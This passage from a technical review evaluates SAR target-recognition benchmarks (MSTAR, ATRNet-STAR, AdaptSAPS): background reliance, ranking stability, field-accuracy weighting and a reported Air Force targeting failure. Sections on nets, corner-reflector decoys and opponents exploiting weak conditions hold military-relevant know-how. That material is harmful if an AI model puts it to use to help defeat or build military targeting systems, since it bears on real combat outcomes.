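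Still, the background outside the square accounts for only a small part of the loss. Accuracy falls by 74 points with whole chips and by 64 points with only the vehicle square. But the typical box around a vehicle measures 45 × 45 pixels, about a third of the square's area, so the rest of the "vehicle only" input is nearby ground, shadow and whatever overlaps the vehicle. The control therefore probably understates how much the surroundings matter.

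Several other differences between the two sets of scenes could contribute:

- **Number of images.** The scene test trains on 19,584 images, less than a third of the number in SOC-40. If halving the training set costs about five points, this cannot account for most of the 74.
- **Variety of scenes.** Bare soil contains only 11 of the 40 types, so the other 29 have training images from sandstone alone. A network cannot learn which features of a vehicle survive a change of scene if it has only one scene for that vehicle.
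- **Direction of view.** The training scenes have one direction every 30° and the city has one every 5°, so five out of six city directions fall between those in training. This seems to matter little, since Shaya's network did only slightly better at the factory (23.9%), where the spacing is also 30°, than in the city (22.2%).
- **The baseline.** Shaya's 96.8% comes from a random tenth of the training chips, most of which have near-copies in other polarisations or the other band. New recordings of the same scenes would give a lower and fairer starting point.

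The woodland result suggests that trees themselves cause much of the loss in accuracy. The 11 types in woodland also appear on bare soil, so they have more numerous and more varied training images than the other types. Yet Shaya's network recognises only 20.0% of the woodland chips, its lowest score in the three scenes, and using the vehicle square alone gives only 23.9%.

Pretraining on radar images does not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the controls with SARATR-X, a network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of radar images. It scored 16.8% on whole chips in new scenes and 26.1% on the vehicle square. On SOC-40, it scored 67.5% from the background alone, four percentage points more than ConvNeXt. Shaya suggests that this kind of pretraining teaches a network a lot about the texture of terrain, but has not tested the idea.

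The most successful published network on this test, HDANet, is also trained to mark which pixels belong to the vehicle. It classifies 33.6% of the images correctly, only three points more than Shaya's ConvNeXt with the background blanked. LDSF and MS-CVNet, the two networks that use phase, come next with 29.7% and 26.1%. Liu and colleagues think phase helps distinguish a vehicle from clutter.

### Whether the standard ranking carries over

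A developer who can run only one test would like to know whether the winner on SOC-40 will also win elsewhere. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. Rank the n networks on each of two tests, take the difference d between each network's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the ranks of the ten networks, calculated from the scores of Liu and colleagues. The last row gives the correlation with SOC-40.

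| Network | SOC-40 | Band | Depression | Polarisation | Scene | Azimuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| ResNet34 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| ResNet18 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| HDANet | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| VGG16 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| LDSF | 7 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| HiViT | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| MS-CVNet | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
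| ViT | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| **Correlation with SOC-40** | – | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.24 |

For the scene test, the squared differences sum to 148, so ρ = 1 − 888/990 = 0.10. The standard ranking carries over well to new bands, polarisations and depression angles, but not to new scenes or azimuths. The depression result is surprising because networks can lose more than half their accuracy on that test and still rank in nearly the same order.

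Ten networks are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.58 to 0.70 for the scene test, −0.76 to 0.48 for azimuth, and 0.66 to 0.98 for depression angle, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong positive correlation for scenes. Removing ViT alone raises the azimuth correlation from −0.24 to 0.05. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the networks are not a random sample. ResNet18 and ResNet34 differ only in depth, and SARATR-X is a HiViT with different pretraining. The rankings also depend on training. With Shaya's training method, ConvNeXt would be fourth on the scene test instead of seventh.

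A second set of published results shows a different pattern. In *SAR-GTR*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran all seven tests on graph networks, which treat a vehicle's scattering centres as points joined by lines and learn from their arrangement. Among the seven of their systems that combine a graph network with an ordinary convolutional one, the correlation with SOC-40 is 0.86 for scenes, 0.86 for azimuth and only 0.36 for depression angle. These systems' SOC-40 scores range only from 91.4% to 93.3%, so small differences determine their ranks.

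Perhaps systems of similar design differ mainly in overall quality, which shows up in every test, while very different designs have different strengths. This is only a guess, because one group has seven systems and the other has ten. Either way, a developer cannot assume that systems will keep their SOC-40 ranking under a particular change in conditions. For example, of the six detectors that Liu and colleagues tested, the one based on SARATR-X is the best on SOC-40 and the worst in new scenes.

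### Results since the benchmark appeared

Averaged over ten runs, the best system of Xiong and colleagues scores 93.3% on SOC-40, 85.2% on the new band, 73.3% on new polarisations, 37.8% on new depression angles, 31.8% on new scenes and 27.1% on new azimuths. It does not beat the best earlier network on any of the five extended tests, but it comes close to the best score on both scenes and azimuths. HDANet, the earlier leader on scenes, scores 16.4% on azimuths, and ViT, the leader on azimuths, scores 12.9% on scenes.

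The scene score is the unweighted average of the scores in the city, factory and woodland, although woodland supplies only 5% of the test images. Weighting the scenes by their number of images raises it slightly, to about 33.4%, level with HDANet. The same difference in averaging explains why VGG16 has a scene score of 16.6% in this paper and 21.6% in the original benchmark, even though its scores in the individual scenes are almost identical.

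Progress on the standard tests was much faster in 2026. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report 98.4% on SOC-50 in *SARATR-X-v2*, compared with 85.2% for the original SARATR-X. They kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The pretraining data included 68,091 unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images, the same number as in the SOC-40 training set. They removed test images before pretraining, but SOC-50 is a different split. If its test images overlap with the SOC-40 training set, the network may have trained on some of them without their labels.

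They give no scores for the extended ATRNet-STAR tests, and they say their evidence does not establish robustness to other sensors, resolutions or geometric distortion. The classification tests for two other pretrained models from 2026 do not include ATRNet-STAR. With five labelled images per type, *SAMBA* (2026) reaches 95.0% on MSTAR, and the base model in *Pretraining Linear-Time Foundation Models on Information-Thin SAR Images* (2026) reaches 96.9%. The largest version of SARATR-X-v2 scores 98.7% on the same test. With only 50 labelled images, these models are therefore close to the scores that once took thousands, so even this harder form of the MSTAR test leaves little room for measuring further improvement.

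None of these three results shows whether better pretraining helps in a new scene. Shaya's experiments give some reason to doubt it, since the original SARATR-X relied more on the background than ConvNeXt did. Running the new models on the existing scene and azimuth splits, with the background controls, would test this without new radar recordings.

### Other data sets with changed conditions

ATRNet-STAR is unusual in combining many vehicle types with official extended splits. The survey of earlier data sets by Liu and colleagues includes several smaller collections that vary a condition MSTAR holds nearly constant:

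| Data set | Year | Contents | What it adds | Listed as open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QinetiQ | 2004 | 9 vehicle types, 4,006 images | off-centre vehicles, stronger clutter | no |
| Gotcha | 2012 | 13 types, civilian vehicles | wide range of viewing directions | yes |
| MGTD | 2019 | scale models of 2 vehicles, 1,728 images | different laboratory backgrounds in training and test | no |
| NUAAminiSAR | 2022 | 8 military vehicles and an aircraft | several depression angles | no |

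NUAAminiSAR would be the most useful complement to MSTAR because it could add steep views of more military vehicles. Gotcha is public, but its release consists of raw echoes, so researchers have to form the images themselves.

### What civilian vehicles can show about military ones

The 40 types are 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. Much of what the tests measure does not depend on a vehicle's purpose. In a radar image, the roof of a bus shifts towards the radar just as a troop carrier's does, and a tree hides either vehicle in the same way. The tendency of models to learn the background is not specific to civilian vehicles either, since it also appears on MSTAR.

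Training on the civilian vehicles helps networks recognize targets in some other data sets. Liu and colleagues trained networks on SOC-40 and then adapted them to other data sets using five images per type. The earlier training helped a great deal on vehicles and aircraft, but not much on ships.

The accuracies do not carry over to military vehicles. Liu and colleagues sort the 40 types into 21 subclasses, some of which contain very similar vehicles, such as two mini cars from different makers. Confusing those two lowers the score as much as mistaking one for a bus. A military list also contains close pairs, such as the T-62 and the T-72, but these results don't show how often a network would confuse them in a new scene. Scoring the answers by subclass as well as by type would at least show how many errors are confusions between similar vehicles.

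The benchmark also does not test for a different version of a vehicle, added equipment or moved parts. None of its vehicles has a turret, gun or reactive armour, so MSTAR remains the main public source for those conditions despite its small size. The results apply most directly to military trucks, which are built much like civilian ones. For tanks, they are good evidence that a new scene can severely reduce a network's accuracy, but they do not show how large the loss would be.

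## Do the protocols resemble the conditions a fielded system would meet?

The protocols resemble field conditions only in part. They measure accuracy under particular conditions, but not how often a radar in use would meet each one. They also omit much of what is found on a battlefield, including camouflage nets, decoys, bad weather and vehicles that are not on the target list. As a result, no one could calculate from the published scores how often a fielded program would be right.

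### How often each condition occurs

Suppose every image that a system will meet in use belongs to exactly one condition c. If w_c is the share of images in that condition and A_c is the program's accuracy on them, then accuracy in the field is

A_field = Σ w_c A_c

where the shares add up to 1. The public protocols supply some of the accuracies but none of the shares.

The scores that Liu and colleagues published for two networks on ATRNet-STAR show how much the share of each condition matters. The two mixes of conditions in the table are invented.

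| Condition | ConvNeXt | HDANet | Share in mix 1 | Share in mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SOC-40) | 96.0% | 89.1% | 50% | 10% |
| New scenes | 16.5% | 33.6% | 20% | 50% |
| 30° depression angle | 63.2% | 54.0% | 20% | 30% |
| New band | 88.4% | 79.5% | 10% | 10% |

ConvNeXt would be right 73% of the time in mix 1 (0.5 × 96.0 + 0.2 × 16.5 + 0.2 × 63.2 + 0.1 × 88.4) and 46% of the time in mix 2. HDANet would score 70% and 50%, so a buyer should choose ConvNeXt if they expect mix 1 and HDANet if they expect mix 2.

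Moving one percentage point of the images from the standard condition to new scenes lowers ConvNeXt's score by 0.8 points, while moving it to the new band lowers the score by less than 0.1. A buyer therefore needs a good estimate of how often the system will see unfamiliar terrain, but only a rough estimate of how often it will use the new band.

The four scores also come from four separately trained copies of each network. The copy that scored 96.0% was trained on images from all five scenes, all four angles and both bands, so none of the other three conditions would have been new to it. A user would field a single trained copy, and nobody has published all four scores for one.

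The mix of vehicle types matters in the same way. If a program recognises trucks better than tanks, its accuracy depends on how many of each are in the area. The proportions in a test set reflect only what the organisers recorded.

Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007), in *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment*, set out to model how operating conditions are distributed in the "real world". They sorted the conditions into four groups: sensor, environment, target and the training of the recognition program. The performance models that Ross and colleagues described in 2016 would give the accuracy under each condition. Combining the two would give an estimate of field accuracy, but the estimate would be only as good as the assumed distribution, which could become wrong if a war began in a new region.

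### When conditions change together

The formula requires each image to belong to only one condition. A vehicle seen from an unfamiliar angle among unfamiliar trees belongs to two of the conditions in the table, so neither condition's score applies to it.

There is no safe way to calculate accuracy in a new scene at 30° from the known accuracies for each change alone. At 30°, ConvNeXt keeps 66% of its standard accuracy. If it also kept 66% of its new-scene accuracy, it would score 10.9% in a new scene at 30°. That is poor, but above the 2.5% expected from guessing, so the program would still be extracting some information from the image. Adding the two effects on the log-odds scale, as Higdon recommended, gives 1.4%, which is worse than guessing.

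ATRNet-STAR contains the images needed for a direct test. A researcher could train a network on the sandstone and bare soil images at 15°, about 4,900 in the ground-range version, and test it on the other three scenes at 30°. Comparing it with a second network, trained on the same number of images spread over all four angles, would show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the new angle.

It is just as hard to work out how often conditions occur together. Suppose 30% of vehicles stand in woodland and 20% are under nets. If crews put up nets regardless of terrain, 6% of vehicles are in woodland under a net, but if they put them up only in woodland, the figure is 20%. A probabilistic graphical model can make the probability of a net depend on the terrain. Researchers use such models to choose the conditions for simulated test images, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

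Dudgeon called measuring, storing and modelling all the variations of a vehicle in combination "an onerous task indeed", but thought that context, prior information and other sensors could reduce the number of possibilities. In this respect, recognition can be easier in the field than in the test. Suppose a program assumes that all types are equally common and gives a 60% probability to T-72 and 40% to T-62. If an analyst knows that the enemy units nearby have nine T-72s for every T-62, the probability of a T-72 rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04) = 93%. Tests on single chips don't measure the benefit of such knowledge, or of a second look from another direction.

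### What the MSTAR tests leave out

MSTAR's evaluators warned in 1998 that even their extended tests did not cover the battlefield problem, and the public tests cover less than those did.

**Terrain and weather.** Liu and colleagues note that MSTAR includes three areas of grassland but that most of the public images come from the same location. Its vehicles stood in Alabama in September and in Florida in November, so none of them is on snow. ATRNet-STAR has more varied terrain, and ConvNeXt's score of 16.5% shows how much terrain can matter, but its weather is nearly uniform because the team recorded mostly at night, without rain and in a light breeze. Radar waves pass through cloud, but rain still changes the image because wet soil reflects more strongly than dry soil. Wind also changes it because branches move while the radar is recording. At a depression angle of 15° and a height of 150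 m, ATRNet-STAR's drone was about 580 m from the vehicle. To reach a resolution of 0.15 m at that distance, it had to record along roughly 60 m of its path, which took six seconds at 10 m/s. A branch that sways by a centimetre or two in that time smears across the image. Stronger wind would therefore change the woodland images, and no published score includes that effect.

**Nets and improvised armour.** Dudgeon lists radar-scattering nets among the ways an enemy can deliberately alter a vehicle's image. The wave passes through the net twice, so a net that lets through a tenth of the power each way reduces the vehicle's echo to a hundredth. The net also adds its own echo. MSTAR includes neither nets nor improvised armour. One T-72 has factory-made reactive armour, but this is a poor substitute because improvised cages and plates differ from vehicle to vehicle.

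**Decoys.** A decoy for radar can be cheap because a small metal corner gives a strong echo. Three triangular plates that meet at right angles, with inner edges of length a, have a radar cross-section (a measure of echo strength) of up to

σ = 4πa⁴/(3λ²)

A triangular trihedral corner reflector with 30 cm edges has a peak radar cross section of about 38 m² at a wavelength of 3 cm, nearly 500 times the area of its opening. A decoy made of several such reflectors on a wooden frame would produce a cluster of bright points in a radar image, though imitating a particular tank from every direction would be much harder. MSTAR contains no decoys, and the closest object in it is SLICY, a geometric test object.

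**Other sensors.** All MSTAR vehicle images come from one Sandia radar, and even another radar in the same band can produce rather different images. *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification* (2025) compares MSTAR with images from SETHI, another X-band radar. SETHI recorded in stripmap mode, in which the antenna points in a fixed direction and images a strip of ground as the radar moves, while the MSTAR radar used spotlight mode, which keeps the antenna pointed at one place. The range of pixel values and the image sizes also differ. The band test on ATRNet-STAR does not cover such differences, because both of its bands share a drone, a bandwidth and a processing method. Liu and colleagues also recorded some satellite images of the same vehicles, but they are holding these for a later version.

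A fielded system would meet buses, tractors and military vehicles missing from its library, and it would misidentify each of them if it had no "unknown" answer. ATRNet-STAR includes such vehicles under the label "other", but its classification tests leave them out.

**Crowding and movement.** The ATRNet-STAR team kept its vehicles a set distance apart and did not record full car parks. Dudgeon mentions vehicles parked close together as a difficulty, and also vehicles in motion. A SAR image assumes that the scene stands still. If a vehicle at distance R moves towards the radar at speed v while the aircraft flies at speed V, the vehicle appears displaced along the flight path by

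Rv/V

The vehicles in the public MSTAR chips are all parked, although the dataset's name includes the word "moving". A moving vehicle appears in the wrong place in the radar image and is often blurred. For example, a tank approaching at walking pace (1 m/s) appears 50 m from its true position when the aircraft is 5 km away and flying at 100 m/s.

Zhou and colleagues describe the usual design of a complete system, which goes back to Lincoln Laboratory. Pre-screening searches a large image for possible vehicles, discrimination removes false alarms, and classification identifies what is left. MSTAR's standard test measures only classification, so it misses errors made in the earlier stages. If pre-screening finds 90% of the vehicles, discrimination keeps 95% of those and classification correctly identifies 99% of the remainder, the system identifies 85% of the vehicles in the scene. Pre-screening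 can also cut out a chip that is off-centre or includes part of a neighbouring vehicle, which makes classification harder. The detection tests on ATRNet-STAR come closer to measuring a whole system. In new scenes, the average precision of DiffDet4SAR, the best detector there, falls from 90.9% to 37.2%.

Zhou and colleagues add requirements that an accuracy score does not measure. The program has to run within the computing, memory and power limits of an aircraft or satellite, and quickly enough for the answer to be useful.

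### Conditions that an opponent chooses

Unlike rain, which falls however well a program handles it, an opponent can look for the conditions in which the program does worst and create more of them. Dudgeon counts deliberate changes to a vehicle among the causes of variation, and Zhou and colleagues list jamming among the things a system should withstand.

This undermines the use of fixed shares in the weighted sum. Suppose 90% of vehicles are in familiar scenes and 10% in unfamiliar ones when a system enters service. A system with ConvNeXt's scores would be right 88% of the time. If the opponent notices which vehicles escape and moves more vehicles into unfamiliar scenes, so that 60% are there, accuracy falls to 48% even though the program hasn't changed. If hiding had no drawbacks, every vehicle would move and accuracy would fall to the lowest score in the table.

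Hiding has drawbacks that limit how far the shares can shift. A launcher deep in a wood may have to come out to fire, and a net takes time to put up and take down. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times described autonomous targeting as effective in massive offensives, "where targets are not camouflaged". The remark is not about radar, but it fits the general point that usefulness depends on what the other side has had time to do.

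A tester can account for an opponent by reporting both the average score and the worst score among the conditions an opponent could easily create. This would be difficult on MSTAR because the release lacks most of those conditions.

### A comparison with less tidy data

In an early attempt to use data beyond MSTAR, R. Schumacher and K. Rosenbach compared classification results on the public MSTAR images with results on images from QinetiQ, a British defence company (*ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR*, 2004). According to Liu and colleagues, both collections consist of airborne X-band images at 0.3 m resolution, but the vehicles in QinetiQ's images are off-centre and stand in stronger clutter.

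These two differences make the collection a useful complement. On centred chips, a program can learn to associate part of the vehicle with a particular pixel. Here the vehicle's position varies, which prevents this, and the program must also separate the vehicle from brighter surroundings. A fielded system is likely to meet both conditions, since a pre-screening program will not centre every vehicle perfectly.

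However, comparing two collections cannot isolate the cause of a lower score on one of them, because the vehicles, their number, the radar and the ground all differ along with the centring and the clutter. Training on MSTAR and testing on QinetiQ images would be closer to fielding a system, but it would work only for vehicle types in both. Liu and colleagues do not list the QinetiQ images as open access, so most researchers also cannot repeat the comparison with modern networks. They adopted the idea of off-centre vehicles for ATRNet-STAR by adding a random offset when cutting out each chip.

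### The ten missions of AdaptSAPS

AdaptSAPS, the Air Force problem set, is closer to field conditions in a different way, because the program keeps learning as it works. In Wise and colleagues' scheme, each "mission" represents one deployment, and the correct answers stand in for analysts who check the program's work. The idea came partly from a conference discussion in which Steve Welby of DARPA argued that static problems had become less relevant to the military.

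The program only has to separate targets from everything else, including terrain and the "confusers" (SLICY, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer). The clutter comes in four sets. Set A is uniform natural ground, such as grass; set B is edges, corners and large man-made surfaces; set C is trees and rocks; and set D is small buildings, vehicles and similar objects.

| Mission | Targets | Confusers | Clutter set | Targets / confusers / clutter |
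|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benign | nominal T-72s | none | A | 40 / 0 / 60% |
| 2. Baseline | T-72 variants | SLICY | B | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 3. Target-rich | T-72 variants | SLICY | B | 60 / 10 / 30% |
| 4. Target-poor | T-72 variants | SLICY | B | 30 / 10 / 60% |
| 5. Hard clutter | T-72 variants | SLICY | D | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 6. Confusers | T-72 variants | SLICY, truck, bulldozer | B | 40 / 30 / 30% |
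| 7. Tracked targets | tracked types | SLICY | B | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 8. Wheeled targets | combat types | SLICY | B | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 9. Moderate | tracked types | SLICY, truck | C | 40 / 20 / 40% |
| 10. Hard | combat types | SLICY, truck, bulldozer | D | 40 / 30 / 30% |

Missions 2, 3 and 4 differ only in how often targets occur, which the usual MSTAR tests never vary on purpose. If a program flags 90% of targets and 10% of everything else in both the target-rich and target-poor missions, 93% of the chips it flags in the target-rich mission are targets, compared with 79% in the target-poor mission.

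Even the target-poor mission has far more targets than many searches would. Pre-screening produced 1,160 false candidates in MSTAR's 100 images of terrain, so if one image in ten contained a single tank, there would be 116 false candidates for each tank. The same program would flag 90% of the tanks and about 12 other objects per tank, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct.

AdaptSAPS also scores a program's confidence. After each chip, the program gives a probability that the chip shows a target. The score is

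MOPA = (E + 1 − D)/2

and lower is better. D is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random target gets a higher probability than a random non-target. To find E, the tester sorts the answers by probability into five equal groups and compares the average probability in each group with the share of chips that really were targets. A program that reports 90% for a group in which only 25% are targets is off by 0.65 there. Plain accuracy would not distinguish this program from one that made the same mistakes with proper doubt.

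The simulation always gives immediate, correct feedback, whereas a real analyst would often be unsure, late or wrong. Wise and colleagues acknowledge this and planned to add errors in later versions. The feedback and scoring also cover only whether a target is present, so a program could do well without being able to tell a T-72 from a BMP-2.

Easy clutter is also in short supply. Set A has 120 chips, and the recommended starting set uses 72 of them. The first mission needs about 72 more, so at least about 24 must be chips the program has already been given.

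#### Whether the collection site matters

Assuming that the collection site makes no difference is especially risky in AdaptSAPS, because all the clutter comes from Alabama, while most of the targets come from Florida.

If "T-72 variants" in mission 2 means the nine T-72s that the Air Force table marks as variants, then eight of the nine targets were in Florida, and they supply 91% of the target chips at 15° and 17°. A program that recognised Florida ground and called everything on it a target would be right about all of the clutter and wrong only about SLICY, which was also in Florida, and the one Alabama tank. Its accuracy would be 87%, compared with 60% for always answering "no target". In mission 6, where more of the non-targets come from Florida, the same rule would score only 67%.

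The program would not learn this rule from its starting set, which is entirely from Alabama. It could learn the rule from the feedback during the missions, and the result would look like successful adaptation. Wise and colleagues told users not to use the place, time or coordinates in the file header, but the pixels showing the ground may contain the same information.

A program might be able to distinguish the two sites from the ground alone, though both are flat grassland, which would make it harder. There is good evidence that the surroundings in MSTAR chips carry information about the vehicle. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues point out in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (2017) that some methods classified the chips well even with the vehicles hidden, and Shaya found the same with a modern network. The T-72 is the only type at both sites, so a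 tester could check directly by blanking out the tank and training a program to name the site. If the program succeeded on tanks that were not in training, the assumption would be unsafe.

Fixing the problem would require clutter images from Florida, and the public release has none. Until such images are available, AdaptSAPS users can at least report results for Alabama and Florida targets separately.

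The problem set seems to have had little effect on testing practice. By January 2004, 41 users had downloaded it from the Air Force site, and another site had recorded 295 downloads. Many of those who answered a questionnaire were still experimenting and had no real conclusions.

### A reported failure

Armed forces rarely publish how their recognition programs perform, so the few accounts of performance outside the benchmarks give little detail. The best-known account, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021), quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, on a recent test of an experimental program.

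The program first used a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. With a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was about 25% accurate. Simpson was more worried that it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", which he blamed on the training data.

The article gives no accuracy for the original conditions. The 90% in the often-repeated fall from 90% to 25% was the program's confidence. The failure happened in a test, not in combat. The article also does not name the type of sensor. A view from almost directly above suits SAR poorly, because points on either side of the flight path are then at the same distance and their echoes arrive together. A camera is therefore at least as likely, so the 25% cannot be treated as a radar result.

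The episode is still relevant because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and extended tests are meant to cover changes of this kind. The errors also resemble the misidentifications by Shaya's networks when a reference library had gaps.

A program's own accuracy may not be the figure that matters most. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a military test in which a program working alone had a precision of 44%, meaning that fewer than half of its picks were right. Human analysts working alone achieved about 85%, and they exceeded 95% when the program showed them where to look. The account does not name the sensor or give the number of images, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a program too unreliable to use alone can still help an analyst, if it finds most of the targets and the analyst has time to check what it picks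 out. None of the MSTAR protocols measures how much a program helps an analyst.

### What controlled tests do better

A realistic test is not always more informative. In Simpson's example, three things changed at once and accuracy was low, so nobody can tell from the result whether the program needs images from the new sensor, images from above or images of several missiles together. Changing one thing at a time would have shown which of these it needs.

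Controlled tests are also better at measuring rare conditions. Suppose 2% of the vehicles a system meets are under nets. A random sample of 1,000 field images would contain about 20 of them, and if the program recognised half, the standard error would be 11 percentage points. A test with 1,000 independent images of netted vehicles would reduce it to 1.6 points. The tester could then weight the result by any plausible share of netted vehicles, and change that share later without a new test. Testers cannot adjust a single average from one campaign in this way when the terrain or the enemy changes.

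Another reason to start with controlled tests is that collecting new data takes so much work. Eight people spent six months recording ATRNet-STAR, and another 16 spent about four months annotating it. That is more than nine person-years for five scenes in nearly the same weather. By contrast, anyone with a computer can repeat an MSTAR test, and Shaya used existing images to show that networks rely on the background. If a program fails at 45° with a parked, centred and uncovered vehicle on grass, there is little reason to run a trial with nets and trees.

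This defence applies only to tests that change one thing. In MSTAR, the test with turned turrets changes the ground too, and the version test changes the site as well as the tank. The defence also supports using the tests to find weaknesses, but not using a high score to predict performance in the field.

In 1998, Dudgeon recommended a middle course, a standard set of nested problems of increasing complexity. For radar, the first problem could be a known vehicle in the open at a new angle. Later problems could add a new site, then a net, then vehicles that are not on the list, each keeping the earlier changes. The scores would show at which step a program breaks down, and the last problem would be much closer to what a fielded system has to do. Testing some of the changes separately as well would show whether a large drop in score came from the latest change or from its combination with the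 earlier ones.
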